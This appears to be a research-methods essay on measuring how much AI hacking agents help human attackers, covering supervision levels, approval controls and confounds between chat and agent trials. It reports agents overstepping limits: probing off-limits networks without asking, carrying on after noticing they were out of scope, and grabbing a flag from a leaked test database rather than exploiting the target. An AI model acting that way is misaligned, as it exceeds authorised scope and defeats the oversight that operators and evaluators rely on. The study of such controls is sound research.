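A fairer test would have retried every challenge with and without a person, giving each attempt the same extra time and money. It would also have used operators who didn't know where the agent had failed.

One of the two new solves does seem to be due to the person's help. The challenge involved a program with a graphical window, but the agent's environment had no display. Working alone, the agent used up its budget trying to make the program run. On the second attempt, a person with relevant experience told it to study the program's code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later prompted it to look at more of the code. Another unattended attempt would have run into the same display and firewall problems.

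Part of what looks like the operator's contribution was repairing a poor set-up. The researchers could have given the agent a display and the file beforehand, and better scaffolds will need less of this help. The advice to stop trying to run the program, however, corrected the agent's judgement about what to do next.

Lin and colleagues also gave their agent, ARTEMIS, written hints after it failed. They picked four weaknesses that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and had it look for each one with five levels of hint, the most general of which only named the machine. ARTEMIS found every weakness at least once, but it usually needed more than the machine's name. They conclude that ARTEMIS has more trouble recognising a weakness than exploiting it.

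An operator might supply this kind of hint, so there is reason to expect a positive operator increment on such networks. But the people who gave these hints already knew the answer. An operator in a real test would first have to suspect the right weakness, and would sometimes send the agent after one that didn't exist. The researchers also ran each combination of weakness and hint only once, so the results for any particular hint level are mostly noise.

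People and agents also overlook different things, which is another reason to expect a benefit from combining them. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to control a Windows machine through a graphical remote console, which ARTEMIS missed in its main runs. The professionals who tried to get into an old server gave up when their browsers refused to load its web page, but both versions of ARTEMIS used a command-line tool instead and got in. A tester directing ARTEMIS could in principle have found both weaknesses, if she had noticed what the agent was missing and left it alone where it was doing well.

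### Directing an agent compared with using a chatbot

Neither Yu and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues had a chat condition, and Tang and colleagues had no directed-agent condition during the contest, so none of the three studies can estimate the agent increment, D − C.

The closest thing to an estimate comes from the 2025 edition of an AI contest at CSAW, a student-run security event, where teams chose how to work. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analysed results on the same 16 challenges. On average, 17 teams that consulted a model and ran the tools themselves solved 2.7, two teams with autonomous agents solved 5.5, and three teams that combined an agent with human intervention solved 7.7. Taken at face value, the agent increment (combined teams minus teams that ran the tools themselves) was 5.0 challenges, and the operator increment (combined teams minus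 autonomous agents) was 2.2.

The gaps between these averages are not reliable measures of how much the agents helped. A team that can build or adapt an agent probably knows more about programming and security than one that can't, so it might have done better with a chatbot too. Xi and colleagues point out that the teams may have differed in experience and engineering effort. The operator increment is based on only five teams. The averages also leave out the 16 of 38 teams that had no valid solution to submit. The true gaps could be larger or smaller, depending on how those 16 teams had been working.

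### Keeping to the authorised scope

In the trial by Yu and colleagues, the agent had an even larger effect on overreach than on reaching the internal network. Of the 20 operators, 15 had at least one act of overreach, compared with 2 of the 20 unaided participants. The researchers counted each operation against an off-limits machine, and each scan of an off-limits part of the network, as one act. The trial took place in an isolated environment, so the overreach harmed no outside system.

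The total of 505 acts exaggerates what the typical operator did, because four runs accounted for 87% of it. Those runs had between 85 and 133 acts each, while the median was 5.5. Without those four operators and their unaided partners, more operators than unaided participants still overreached (11 of 16 compared with 2 of 16).

Operators may have overreached more partly because they got further, and someone inside a network can reach more machines, including some that are off limits. This can't be the whole explanation, since at least two of the operators who overreached made no findings on internal machines, and the lone agent overreached 73 times without getting inside. The researchers may also have caught a larger share of the operators' overreach, because they had the agents' logs as well as screen recordings. But they would have had to miss a great deal in the unaided group for that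 to explain the gap between 505 acts and 8.

Sixteen of the 20 operators had lower overreach counts than the lone agent, which had 73. People may have restrained the agent, but a second unattended run might have given a very different count. Lin and colleagues saw no out-of-scope activity from either people or agents. Their agents used different models and a scaffold that wrote instructions for each sub-agent, partly to keep it within scope, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

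The logs from Yu and colleagues suggest ways an operator can fail to prevent overreach. One agent discovered an off-limits part of the network while doing an authorised job and began testing it without asking. Another agent proposed an off-limits network as a next step, and the operator selected it. The agent later recognised that this network was outside the original scope but carried on, treating the operator's choice as permission.

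## Setting levels of human supervision as trial conditions

The operators in the trial by Yu and colleagues could supervise the agent as closely as they liked, and one intervened 8 times in eight hours while another intervened 182 times. The trial therefore can't show what would have happened if everyone had checked every command, or if everyone had typed one instruction and left. To find out, researchers have to assign the level of supervision at random and use levels that software can enforce.

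### Existing scales of supervision

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operating undersea equipment. Several newer scales cover AI agents.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the role they leave to the user:

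- An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for particular actions.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over from the agent at any time.
- A consultant advises an agent that leads the work, and can pause it but not take over.
- An approver responds only when the agent gets stuck, needs a password or proposes a consequential action.
- An observer can read the logs and switch the agent off.

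(Their "operator" is narrower than the usual sense here.)

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from what the agent is capable of. The same agent can therefore run at all five levels, as a trial requires. Most of the roles also correspond to controls that an interface can offer or withhold, such as a button for taking over. The weak point is timing, because consultants and approvers depend on the agent to ask at the right moments, and Feng and colleagues accept that an agent may not reliably identify which actions are consequential. If the agent never asks, the approver becomes an observer in practice, so researchers have to decide in advance what triggers a request.

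*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the scale used for self-driving cars. It defines six degrees of autonomy, from A.0, where the system acts only as its human principal dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight. Several degrees partly describe ability, such as A.4, where the system can perform all tasks independently in certain circumstances. Researchers can't assign an agent to A.4 if it isn't good enough to do the tasks, so the scale is better for describing a finished product than for telling participants what they may do.

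In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared three levels of human supervision in a randomised experiment with 450 people. An agent wrote messages on each participant's behalf in a simulated group chat. Some participants had to approve or edit every message, and others could only watch. For the rest, the software held a message back only when a separate model detected sensitive information in it. The model missed about one sensitive message in six, so these participants had less control than the design intended.

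People who were asked for approval only at risky moments were the most likely to notice that the agent had leaked something private (68%, compared with 62% of those who approved every message). With about 150 people at each level, that gap could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that more approvals mean better supervision.

The four modes in the survey by Yu and colleagues describe who decides and who executes, and they fit penetration testing best. Local assistance, in which the person does the testing and asks for help with parts of it, is close to the chat condition. Researchers could enforce subtask delegation by making the agent stop after each subtask. Joint decision making is harder to enforce, because a scaffold can pause for discussion but can't make the person do more than tell the agent to continue. Goal-level delegation lets the person intervene as needed, which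 is too loose for a trial condition. All 20 operators in the trial began by delegating the whole task, however often they intervened later.

### How practitioners supervise

The survey helps researchers choose realistic levels of supervision. Among the 159 respondents who used language-model tools, 69% said the tools needed human intervention at key decision points. Another 14.5% said they needed frequent intervention, 3% continuous intervention and 13% none. Of the 60 who mainly delegated whole goals, 46 still said some intervention was necessary. A trial that compared only full autonomy with approval of every command would not test the way most of these respondents say they work.

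The problems they reported also varied with how much they delegated. The table shows the share of people in each group who listed each problem among their most frequent.

| Problem | Local assistance (18 people, 11%) | Subtask delegation (27, 17%) | Joint decision making (54, 34%) | Goal-level delegation (60, 38%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstands the environment or where to attack | 56% | 33% | 43% | 28% |
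| Loses track of complex environments | 39% | 59% | 46% | 25% |
| Produces attacks that don't work | 39% | 37% | 39% | 18% |
| Makes wrong technical judgements | 17% | 19% | 28% | 33% |
| Strays outside scope or safety limits | 6% | 26% | 17% | 43% |

Among people who delegated whole goals, the most common complaint was that the agent strayed outside scope or safety limits (43%, compared with 17% of everyone else). Part of this difference may arise because the questionnaire let each respondent name at most two problems, so someone whose agent rarely fails technically has more room to mention scope. People also chose how much to delegate, and those with better tools or easier targets may delegate more. About 96% of the responses came from internet addresses in mainland China, so the shares may differ elsewhere. The survey suggests that a trial of supervision levels should measure overreach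 as well as success, but it can't show that delegation causes overreach.

### Turning levels into settings

Some agent software already has a setting for human supervision. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes the one in AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, which has three values. With "always", the agent asks for human input after every step. With "terminate", it continues until someone tells it to stop, and with "never", it runs without waiting for human input. The setting alone doesn't guarantee supervision. A developer can add an automatic reply, so that an agent set to "always" carries on after a delay. An agent that consults its user may also run other agents that don't. Researchers should therefore test the controls in a practice run before they recruit participants.

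*Approval before each command* gives the operator the most control in theory, but it is slow. If the agent proposes 600 commands in eight hours and each waits 20 seconds for an answer, the agent is idle for 200 minutes, or about 40% of the session. A poor result might then come from lost time rather than bad decisions. The approvals also differ in importance, since one command may list files in a folder and the next may contact fifty machines.

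*Approval between intrusion stages* interrupts the operator less, but researchers have to define a stage. Real attempts go back and forth between stages, and a model that detects new stages will make mistakes, as the detector in the privacy experiment did. Network traffic is a simpler trigger. The lab's firewall can hold the agent's first connection to each part of the network until the operator approves it. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, this would have warned the operator whose agent began testing an off-limits part of the network without asking.

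*A limit on the number of messages* is easy to enforce. The rules must define whether approvals count and cap the length of each message, because otherwise participants will pack a page of instructions into each one. Some may also save their messages for an emergency that never comes. Lassiter and Bent describe research in which users hesitated to prompt an agent because they were unsure how far it would go, so participants need practice before the limit applies.

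*Check-ins at fixed times* give every operator the same number of opportunities to intervene. They also keep operators from using one of their main skills, noticing when to step in. If the agent starts guessing passwords five minutes after an hourly check-in, it may continue for 55 minutes before the operator can intervene.

The *first instruction only* condition is close to the autonomous condition, except that the operator, rather than the researchers, writes the instruction. Comparing the two shows how much the operator's wording helps or hurts.

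### A sample protocol with four levels

This hypothetical protocol could run on a practice network like the one Yu and colleagues used. Each level keeps the previous level's powers and adds one more.

| Level | What the operator may do | How the lab enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First instruction only | Write one instruction of up to 300 words | The scaffold accepts no further messages |
| 2. Hourly check-ins | Also read the log and send up to 100 words at each check-in | The scaffold pauses the agent for five minutes every hour and accepts messages only then |
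| 3. Stage approval | Also approve or reject the agent's first move into each part of the network | The firewall holds the connection until the operator answers |
| 4. Command approval | Also approve, edit or reject every command | The scaffold runs nothing without an answer, including commands from sub-agents |

The trial then proceeds as follows:

1. The researchers fix the model version, the scaffold, the written scope and the eight-hour limit.
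2. They group participants by experience in security and with agents, and randomly assign people within each group to the four levels.
3. Participants practise with their assigned controls for an hour on a different network.
4. The clock starts when the participant sends the first instruction. It keeps running while the agent waits for an answer, because waiting is a real cost of close supervision, and the session log records the waiting time separately.
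5. If an operator doesn't answer a request, the agent waits. Operators don't run commands themselves or use any other AI.
6. A researcher watches every run, but stops it only if it threatens systems outside the lab.
7. Experts score the results without knowing the participant's level.

Adding one power at a time makes the differences easier to interpret. Subtracting the level 3 result from the level 4 result, for example, gives the effect of adding command approval, including the delay it causes. This design also avoids comparisons like the one Cihon and colleagues raise, where it is unclear whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval after each mouse click.

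Access controls on off-limits machines need to be the same at every level of supervision. For real penetration tests, Yu and colleagues recommend enforcing scope with technical controls, such as network restrictions, instead of relying on human supervision. Blocking those machines in a trial would leave no overreach to measure, but if the trial runs in an isolated lab, researchers can leave them reachable and record what happens.

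Feng and colleagues propose a different procedure, assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts the tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a person helps a little in the next round and more in each later one, until the agent reaches that rate. This finds the least human involvement the agent needs, which matters for risk because an agent that fails alone but succeeds after one routine approval is about as dangerous as one that needs no approval. But by the third round the agent has had three attempts, and the person may have learned from the failures, so the procedure can overstate how much supervision helps. Researchers could avoid this bias by using new people and fresh copies of the network at each level of supervision.

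### When people don't supervise as assigned

Even when a trial enforces requests for approval, people may not read them. Feng and colleagues warn that disengaged approvers may just rubber-stamp whatever the agent proposes. In that case, level 4 could differ from level 1 only by several hundred extra clicks.

People can supervise an assistant less closely than they intend, as happened in the CTF that Tang and colleagues studied. Beforehand, 61% of participants expected to refine solutions together with the chat assistant, 63% expected to ask it for confirmation and 41% expected to reject some of its suggestions. In the chat logs, these patterns had an average prevalence of 16%, compared with 38% for delegating a whole task, often by pasting in the challenge and asking the assistant to solve it. These percentages exaggerate the gap because the first set counts people and the second measures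 how often they did something, so a participant who refined solutions with the assistant on one task in six would still have done what she expected to do.

The timings are stronger evidence that participants were mostly passing text between the model and the computer. Most had said they preferred to understand commands and code before running them, but the median time between the assistant's suggestion and the participant's message with the output was 23 seconds. That included any reading, as well as running the command and pasting the output. Participants approved proposed next steps after a median of 14 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggested commands. Some rejections are probably missing, since a person can ignore a bad suggestion without telling the assistant. But the person who wrote the CTF's challenges reviewed a selection of the logs and also thought that participants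 were mostly passing text along.

Carrying out a chatbot's suggestion takes some work, but approving an agent's command takes one click, which probably makes the habit easier to fall into. On the other hand, a bad command in a CTF does little harm, and a professional who could crash a client's server has more reason to read each command before approving it. In the survey by Yu and colleagues, 75% of users reported substantial checking of a model's output before building on it, but the findings suggest they may check less than they think.

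### Manipulation checks

A manipulation check tests whether participants received the treatment the researchers intended. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) suggests several for AI agents in banks that would also work in a hacking trial: how long people take to approve an action, how often they edit it and how often they reject it. An operator who approves a twenty-line command one second after it appears can't have read it. A long delay is weaker evidence of care, because the operator may have been doing something else.

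A low rejection rate may just mean that the agent's proposals are good. If 99% of them are sound, a careful operator should approve 99%, and a careless one who approves everything will have almost the same rejection rate. To tell the two apart, Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally inserting a harmless but clearly wrong proposal, which the software intercepts if the operator approves it. An operator who catches nine out of ten of these is reading the requests, and one who catches none probably isn't. In a trial, the planted proposals would take up time and might make operators more suspicious, which would change the treatment. Researchers could put them in a separate exercise after the main session, although people may behave differently there.

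### Analysing the assigned or the actual level

The checks may show that many people did not supervise as assigned. Suppose researchers assign 100 people to approve the agent's commands and 100 to give only the first instruction. In the approval group, 40 people review the commands carefully and 28 of them succeed (70%). The other 60 approve everything and 24 of them succeed (40%). The approval group therefore has 52 successes, compared with 50 in the first-instruction group. Comparing the groups as assigned, command approval raises success by 2 percentage points.

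A trial should compare people by the level of supervision they were assigned, even if they didn't follow it. Hsu and colleagues would classify a deployment with reflexive approvals by how it really runs, whatever its settings, which is sensible for a bank that wants to know what it is running. In a trial, doing this would move the 60 rubber-stampers into the lighter supervision group. The comparison would then be 70% for careful reviewers and 46% for everybody else, a gap of 24 points.

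Most of that gap could come from skill. Suppose the 40 careful reviewers are better hackers, and 65% of them would have succeeded with only a first instruction. Careful reviewing then raised their success rate by 5 points, not 24. Dropping the rubber-stampers has the same problem, since it would compare 70% with 50%. Zhang and colleagues kept 450 of 538 responses after exclusions that included a manipulation check. Such exclusions are safe only if they leave similar kinds of people in each condition.

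The analysis by assigned condition should therefore come first, with the manipulation checks reported beside it. In this example, dividing the 2-point effect by the 40% who reviewed carefully recovers the 5 points. As with installing the agent, this works only if the assignment had no effect on people who didn't review carefully. That is doubtful here, because even approving an action without thought delays the agent.

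### Fixed levels or free choice

Real attackers and penetration testers decide how closely to supervise an agent, and may change their minds halfway through. A trial that lets operators do the same is closer to real use, but it makes the effect of supervision hard to isolate. Among the 20 operators in the trial by Yu and colleagues, those who intervened more tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.70 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). Intervening more might have raised their scores, or skilled testers, who would have scored higher anyway, might have seen more reasons to intervene.

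Success can also cause interventions. An agent that gets further into a network finds more machines and raises more questions about what to do next. Just over half of the interventions were replies to an agent that had paused. The pattern also had clear exceptions. For example, one operator scored 126 with 27 interventions, while another scored 135 with 83.

Fixed levels remove the confounding, but they assign some people a level they would not choose. If experts do best with light supervision and beginners with close supervision, no fixed level suits everyone. A group free to choose could outperform all four fixed-level groups, but it could also do worse than some of them if people are poor judges of how much to interfere.

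Letting participants choose their own level of supervision is the better directed-agent condition for estimating how much uplift an agent gives attackers, because attackers who can turn approvals off won't have to approve each command. Fixed levels are more useful to a developer deciding whether to build a compulsory approval step into its product, or to a security firm writing rules for its testers. A trial with enough participants can serve both purposes by adding a fifth group that chooses its own level.

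Researchers can also ask participants, before random assignment, which level of supervision they would prefer. Among those who would prefer to send one instruction and leave, some will be assigned to do that and others will have to approve every command. Random assignment makes these two groups comparable, so the difference in their results shows the effect of close supervision on people who wouldn't have chosen it.

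## Keeping the chat and agent conditions comparable

People who switch from a chatbot to an agent often get a newer model at the same time, and the agent may also have more tools, a larger budget or fewer refusals. Unless a trial keeps these the same in both conditions, the agent increment it measures will include their effects. Two studies of the same hacking exercises, both by the American research organisation RAND, show how much can change at once.

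### What changed between RAND's two studies

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) commissioned the first study, a randomised trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Aguirre and colleagues gave half of their 157 participants access to AI models and asked everyone to attempt three attack chains, each covering a whole operation. Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant, and hardly anyone finished the harder chains. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain, so the models may have helped them more with getting started than with the later steps.

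Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and it solved each one in under an hour. Replacing a chatbot with an agent may not explain all of this apparently large improvement, because much else changed too.

| | Trial with participants | Re-test with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Models | o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 |
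| Interface | Chatbots | Claude Code, which runs commands itself |
| Person in charge | Novices and technical participants | The researchers, using simple prompts |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Result reported | Share of participants who finished | Whether the agents solved each challenge |
| Refusals | Half of those with AI access met at least one | None that prevented a solution |
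| Leftovers | Not a reported problem | One model used another's earlier progress |

The time limits can't explain the improvement, because the participants had more time than the agents needed. Any of the other differences might have contributed. The number of attempts also matters, because the trial's success rates count everyone who failed, while an agent can be said to "solve each challenge" whether it succeeded on its first run or its fifth.

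The two studies show that in April 2026 a publicly available agent could solve exercises that most people using 2025 chatbots had failed to solve. They can't show whether the better models or the ability to run commands made the difference. Novices might have finished the harder chains with Opus 4.6 in a chat window, or with Opus 4.1 in Claude Code, but neither study tested those combinations. The studies also don't measure an agent increment, because no novices directed the agents.

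A newer model alone can make a large difference to an agent's success rate. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find a flaw in a real program, demonstrate it and fix it. In OpenAI's Codex scaffold, with a limit of $10 and 90 minutes per task, GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 20.7% of tasks and the later GPT-5.4 on 65.9%. The GPT-5.4 test used a larger set of tasks, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 45 points.

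### Testing both models with both interfaces

Researchers can separate the effect of using an agent from the effect of using a newer model by randomly assigning novices to four groups: old model with chat, old model with an agent, new model with chat, and new model with an agent. The table gives invented success rates, with the differences in percentage points.

| | Chat | Directed agent | Effect of the agent |
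|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 30% | 10 |
| New model | 35% | 75% | 40 |
| Effect of the new model | 15 | 45 | Interaction: 30 |

Comparing only the old chatbot with the new agent, as RAND's pair of studies roughly does, gives a difference of 55 points. In the full table, 15 of those points come from the new model alone, 10 come from the agent alone, and the remaining 30 appear only when people have both. Those 30 points are the interaction, (75 − 35) − (30 − 20) = 30.

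The effect of the agent is 10 points with the old model and 40 with the new one. With an interaction this large, the average effect of 25 points wouldn't be the right figure for either model.

The same 55 points could also arise if novices succeeded 25% of the time with the old agent and 70% with the new chatbot. The new model would then add 50 points and the agent 5, with no interaction. Releasing the new model only as a chatbot would lower novices' success rate slightly, from 75% to 70%. In the first example, it would lower the rate from 75% to 35%.

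*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls a two-by-two grid the minimum valid design for separating the effects of models from those of scaffolds ("harness" is another word for scaffold). The design holds constant the task order, computing environment, scoring script, model settings and stopping rules. A trial with people must also keep the participants comparable by drawing all four groups from the same pool over the same period.

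The design needs more participants, because estimating an interaction as precisely as an average effect takes about four times as many. It also relies on old models, which developers may withdraw. Shi and colleagues left Gemini 3 Pro out of one analysis because it had been deprecated. Researchers can keep copies of open-weight models, but for other models they have to run the old-model groups before the developer withdraws access.

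If a full trial is too expensive, researchers can get part of the answer from autonomous runs. RAND could give its challenges to Opus 4.1 in Claude Code without recruiting participants. If Opus 4.1 solved them all, the agents' success didn't depend on the newer models. If it failed, the newer models probably mattered, but researchers would still need participants to learn how well novices do with those models in a chat window.

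### When the scaffold's effect depends on the model

Tang and colleagues provide data on an interaction between models and scaffolds, though not between models and chat. Their 12 autonomous configurations each attempted the same 17 CTF challenges. The NYU and Cybench scaffolds come from academic CTF research, and the proprietary one is a security assistant. The table shows how many challenges each configuration solved.

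| Model | Proprietary | Claude Code | NYU | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| Opus 4.1 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Haiku 3.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Sonnet 4.5 solved nine more challenges with the proprietary scaffold than with Cybench, while Haiku 3.5 solved only two more, so the interaction between model and scaffold is seven challenges. In a trial with Haiku, the choice among the first three scaffolds would have seemed to make no difference, but in a trial with Sonnet, the best scaffold would have led the third best by five challenges.

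The interaction is much smaller in proportional terms, since the better scaffold multiplied Sonnet's score by four and Haiku's by three. Uplift is usually measured as a difference in percentage points, so the first calculation is the relevant one here. Both calculations are imprecise because there are only 17 challenges and one score per configuration.

Tang and colleagues attribute the gaps mainly to tools. The proprietary scaffold and Claude Code let the model type ordinary commands and install whatever it needed. The other two scaffolds gave it a fixed set of tools or unfamiliar substitutes for ordinary commands. One network tool couldn't hold a back-and-forth session with a website, so no model could have solved a challenge that required one. Sonnet apparently made better use of the extra freedom than Haiku did.

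A scaffold may also suit only some targets. Incalmo is a toolkit that turns a model's plans into specific commands. In tests Anthropic describes on ten simulated networks, none of the six models completed an attack without Incalmo. With it, models fully compromised five of the networks and partly compromised four more. But the researchers had built some of the tools with those networks in mind. When Lin and colleagues tried Incalmo on a real university network, it stalled while gathering information and found nothing.

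The choice among good general-purpose scaffolds may matter less. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that neither Claude Code nor Codex did significantly better than METR's own default scaffolds. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) used two models to compare three scaffolds on 50 programming tasks. Success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, but the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

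A scaffold that costs more to run will succeed less often if its budget runs out before it finishes. In tests by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 10.6% of tasks in Claude Code and 5.4% in OpenHands, with the same limits on time and money. OpenHands used up its budget faster because it tended to load entire files, while Claude Code searched for the relevant lines.

### Tools and network access

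If the agent's machine lacks a display or a network connection that a chat participant's computer has, the agent increment will be too low. Lin and colleagues avoided much of this problem by giving people and agents the same virtual machine.

Scaffolds can still bring software of their own. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks, two scaffolds supplied a different version of one program than the scoring system used. The mismatch crashed the scoring system, and 13 runs counted as failures as a result. A practice exercise with a known solution, run in every condition, would catch many such faults before the trial begins.

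Internet access matters because solutions to published exercises are often online. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 5% of its runs when the network was open, and in most of those runs it downloaded the project the task came from. A participant with a search engine could do something similar.

The fairest arrangement is to give the person, the chatbot and the agent the same list of permitted sites, and to use newly written exercises. Researchers should also check whether the model has its own web search, which may run on the developer's servers, where the lab's firewall can't block it.

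### Time, money and attempts

Agents can use far more computing than chat participants, and the extra computing improves their performance. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that each doubling of the computing spent on a run improved performance by a roughly constant amount, with no sign of a plateau. Shi and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 succeeded on 37.9% of tasks with a $10 limit and 62.6% without one.

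The choice of spending limit can change which model does better. Sonnet 4.5 did better than the more expensive Opus 4.5 with a limit of $2 per task (5.5% compared with 2.0%), but worse with a limit of $10 (10.6% compared with 19.2%).

The chat and agent conditions should get equal working time and money rather than equal numbers of tokens. A person who has to read the answers and type the commands can't get through hundreds of millions of tokens in a day, and an agent limited to the number she can use would be unrealistically weak. Both groups might get eight hours and $100 of model fees, for example, with the researchers reporting how much each participant spent.

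A generous limit also lets researchers estimate results for smaller limits. If the session log records the time and cost at which each participant captured the flag, researchers can count how many succeeded within the first $10 or the first hour. These estimates assume that participants would have worked the same way under a smaller limit, which becomes less plausible as the limit gets tighter.

Extra attempts are another hidden advantage. Tang and colleagues, for example, allowed their agents three per challenge. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of the three would succeed 66% of the time. The benefit is smaller when an agent keeps making the same mistake, as Shi and colleagues report agents usually do. A trial can avoid this problem by letting people in both conditions restart as often as they like within one fixed-length session.

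### Refusals

In RAND's trial, 40% of the participants who met a refusal, or about one in five of everyone with AI access, needed three or more follow-up messages. If refusals had been rarer in an agent group, part of any gain over chat would have come from weaker safeguards rather than from the agent's ability to run commands.

Refusals can differ between the chat and agent conditions even when both use the same model. In the study by Lin and colleagues, Claude Code and another scaffold refused the penetration test and found nothing, while ARTEMIS met no refusals with the same underlying models. A trial that compared chat with Claude Code on that network might have found that the agent helped less than chat. RAND's later result with Claude Code suggests that refusals can change a great deal between model versions or kinds of task.

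Refusals also depend on the user. In the contest that Tang and colleagues studied, 91% of refusals were in the chat logs of people with little AI experience, who made up only about half of the participants. In a biology study described by Scale Labs, however, refusals didn't appear to matter much. Researchers therefore can't assume a standard correction for them.

To isolate the effect of running commands, researchers should ask the developer for the same low-refusal version of the model in both conditions. If each product keeps its normal safeguards instead, they should report how many refusals occurred in each condition, how much time participants lost to refusals, and how many participants gave up after being refused.

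### Practice with the interface

Most people who join a trial have used a chatbot, but many have never directed an agent, so the chat group starts with an advantage unless participants are trained. Tang and colleagues gave their participants a two-minute video about the chat assistant. That may be enough for a familiar kind of interface, but it is probably too little for an agent.

Their results suggest that experience with AI matters. Of the participants with little CTF expertise but a lot of AI expertise, 64% achieved intermediate or high scores. Of those with neither, 85% solved at most one challenge. But the researchers measured AI expertise by how many security challenges a person had solved with AI, so the AI experts had probably learned some security too.

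It is better to train everyone until they can complete a simple practice exercise with their assigned tool, and to record how long it takes, because equal training time doesn't guarantee equal skill.

Participants who are new to agents will become harder to find. In an update on a trial with software developers, METR (2026) reported that more developers had started using agents during 2025 and that recruiting and keeping participants had become more difficult. Those willing to risk being assigned to a chatbot may increasingly be people who don't rely on agents, and they may benefit less from using an agent.

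### Leftovers from earlier runs

Sperisen and colleagues saw one model benefit from progress that a different model had already made, which saved it time and money. For example, an earlier run might have left an account open or a password in a file. The later model's time and cost are then a poor guide to how it would do on a fresh target. In a trial, this would make whichever condition tended to come second look better than it was.

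Even information about a failed attempt can be useful. Shi and colleagues gave agents a second try at tasks they had failed, along with a summary of the first try and an explanation of what went wrong. This raised Opus 4.5's overall success rate from 34.1% to 41.2% and Sonnet 4.5's from 10.6% to 15.4%.

Rebuilding the target from a clean copy before each session removes most traces of earlier sessions. The participant's machine and the agent's memory need to be reset too. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes how scaffolds can store records of past work and retrieve them in later sessions. A scaffold with this feature could carry a solution from one participant to the next, even if the target had been rebuilt.

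The lab's own systems can leak answers too. SC Media reported that an agent found a misconfigured database in the testing environment. The database held details of the running agents as well as the challenge's flag, which the agent submitted. A real attacker would welcome such a shortcut, but using it doesn't show whether the agent could exploit the weakness the exercise was supposed to test.

Giving each session its own flag makes copying easy to detect, since a flag from another session will be wrong. This doesn't help if the session's own flag leaks, so researchers also have to check where the agent found the flag. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) checks this in the logs of 1,400 attempts. It counts a solve as genuine only if the logs show that the agent exploited the target and then got the flag from it.

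Nobody can reset a participant's memory, so each person should see an exercise only once and shouldn't discuss it with others until the trial is over.

### How much to equalise

Researchers can make the chat and agent conditions too similar. An attacker who starts using Claude Code gets its tools, memory and file search together, so this scaffold is arguably part of the treatment. If researchers remove these features to make the agent more like the chatbot, they will measure a product that nobody uses.

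This objection is mostly right for the agent increment. The scaffold turns a model into an agent, so removing every difference between the conditions would leave two chat groups. But the objection doesn't justify giving one group a newer model, a half-solved exercise or three attempts instead of one.

A difference between the chat and agent conditions can reasonably stay if people would also get it by switching products outside the lab. Switching would give them the agent's ability to run commands, and perhaps its different pattern of refusals, but not a target that someone else had already broken into. A newer model is a borderline case, because people often get one when they switch. Researchers can usefully measure the combined effect of the agent and the newer model if they want to know how much more attackers can do than a year ago, but they shouldn't call the result the effect of agents.

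Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept that the scaffold is part of what people use, and they want its effect separated from the model's only when a study makes claims about models. In their experiment, three models tried the same 100 programming tasks in three scaffolds. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while the models differed by at most 5 points within any scaffold. But the researchers had chosen models of similar ability, so the model effect was bound to be small. Tang and colleagues tested models that were much less alike and found that both the model and the scaffold had large effects.

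In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) measured the reliability of agent rankings on a scale where 1 is perfect. Rankings of model and scaffold combinations scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84, because a different scaffold could change the order. Even infinitely many more tasks of the same kind would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10.

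Adding a second scaffold would therefore support conclusions about agents in general better than adding more exercises would. Researchers could randomly assign half of the directed-agent group to each scaffold. If they can't recruit enough people for that, they could compare the scaffolds in autonomous runs.

Attackers can also use more than one scaffold. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) tested several with the same model on 33 CTF challenges. The best scaffolds solved 15 each, and four together solved 17. Some of that gain may come from the extra attempts, but an operator who switches scaffolds when the first one gets stuck would still benefit.

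## Recording and classifying what the operator does

Two operators in the same trial condition can intervene in very different ways. To find out what each one contributed, researchers need a detailed session log and a classification method that other people could repeat.

### What to record

| Record | Why it matters | Common gap |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's prompts, in full | They are the interventions to classify | Some software hides the text by default |
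| Model's outputs | They show what the operator was answering | Long outputs get cut off |
| Tool calls and results | They show what the agent did next and whether a reported finding is real | Rejected calls have no result |
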